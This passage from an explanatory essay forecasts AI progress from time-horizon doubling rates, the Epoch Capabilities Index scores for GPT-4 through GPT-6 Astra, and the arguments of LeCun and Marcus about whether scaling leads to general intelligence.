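The forecast depends on which part of the trend we extend. Anthropic reports that the horizon has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, around May 2027. METR's doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 gives January 2027, and its doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 gives February 2028. A model with a 160-hour horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. The tasks also have clear results that a program can usually check, so they resemble maths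 and code more than running a company.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The increase since GPT-5 is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Like Elo, the index is useful for comparing models, but a point does not correspond to any particular amount of work.

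Progress in games would have been a poor guide to how well AI could do software tasks. GPT-4 used about 300 times as much training compute as OpenAI Five and came out four years after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, yet it could only do software tasks that take people a few minutes. Conversely, Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take people about 12 hours but scored 0.5% on the unfamiliar grid games of ARC-AGI-3.

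### Why people still disagree about scaling

Berner and colleagues expected scaling to matter even more for current methods as tasks became harder. Anthropic, which sells AI models, writes that if the trend in time horizons continues, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. The best reason to expect the trend to continue is that the general measures kept rising as companies changed what they scaled, first using more compute to train on text and then adding reinforcement learning and longer thinking. If one source of gains runs out, another may replace it, though this is not guaranteed.

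Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues mainly that predicting text teaches a model too little about the physical world for it to reliably foresee the results of its actions. The slow progress on laundry fits this view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that practice with real robots is slow and expensive. LeCun's argument is much less persuasive for maths and software, where a model can test its work without acting in the physical world.

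Marcus, who questioned whether AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate, also disputes that GPT-6 Astra has reached general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He has long argued that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. KataGo's losses to the ring attack are a good example of such failures. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against his view, although no opponent in those games is looking for the model's mistakes.
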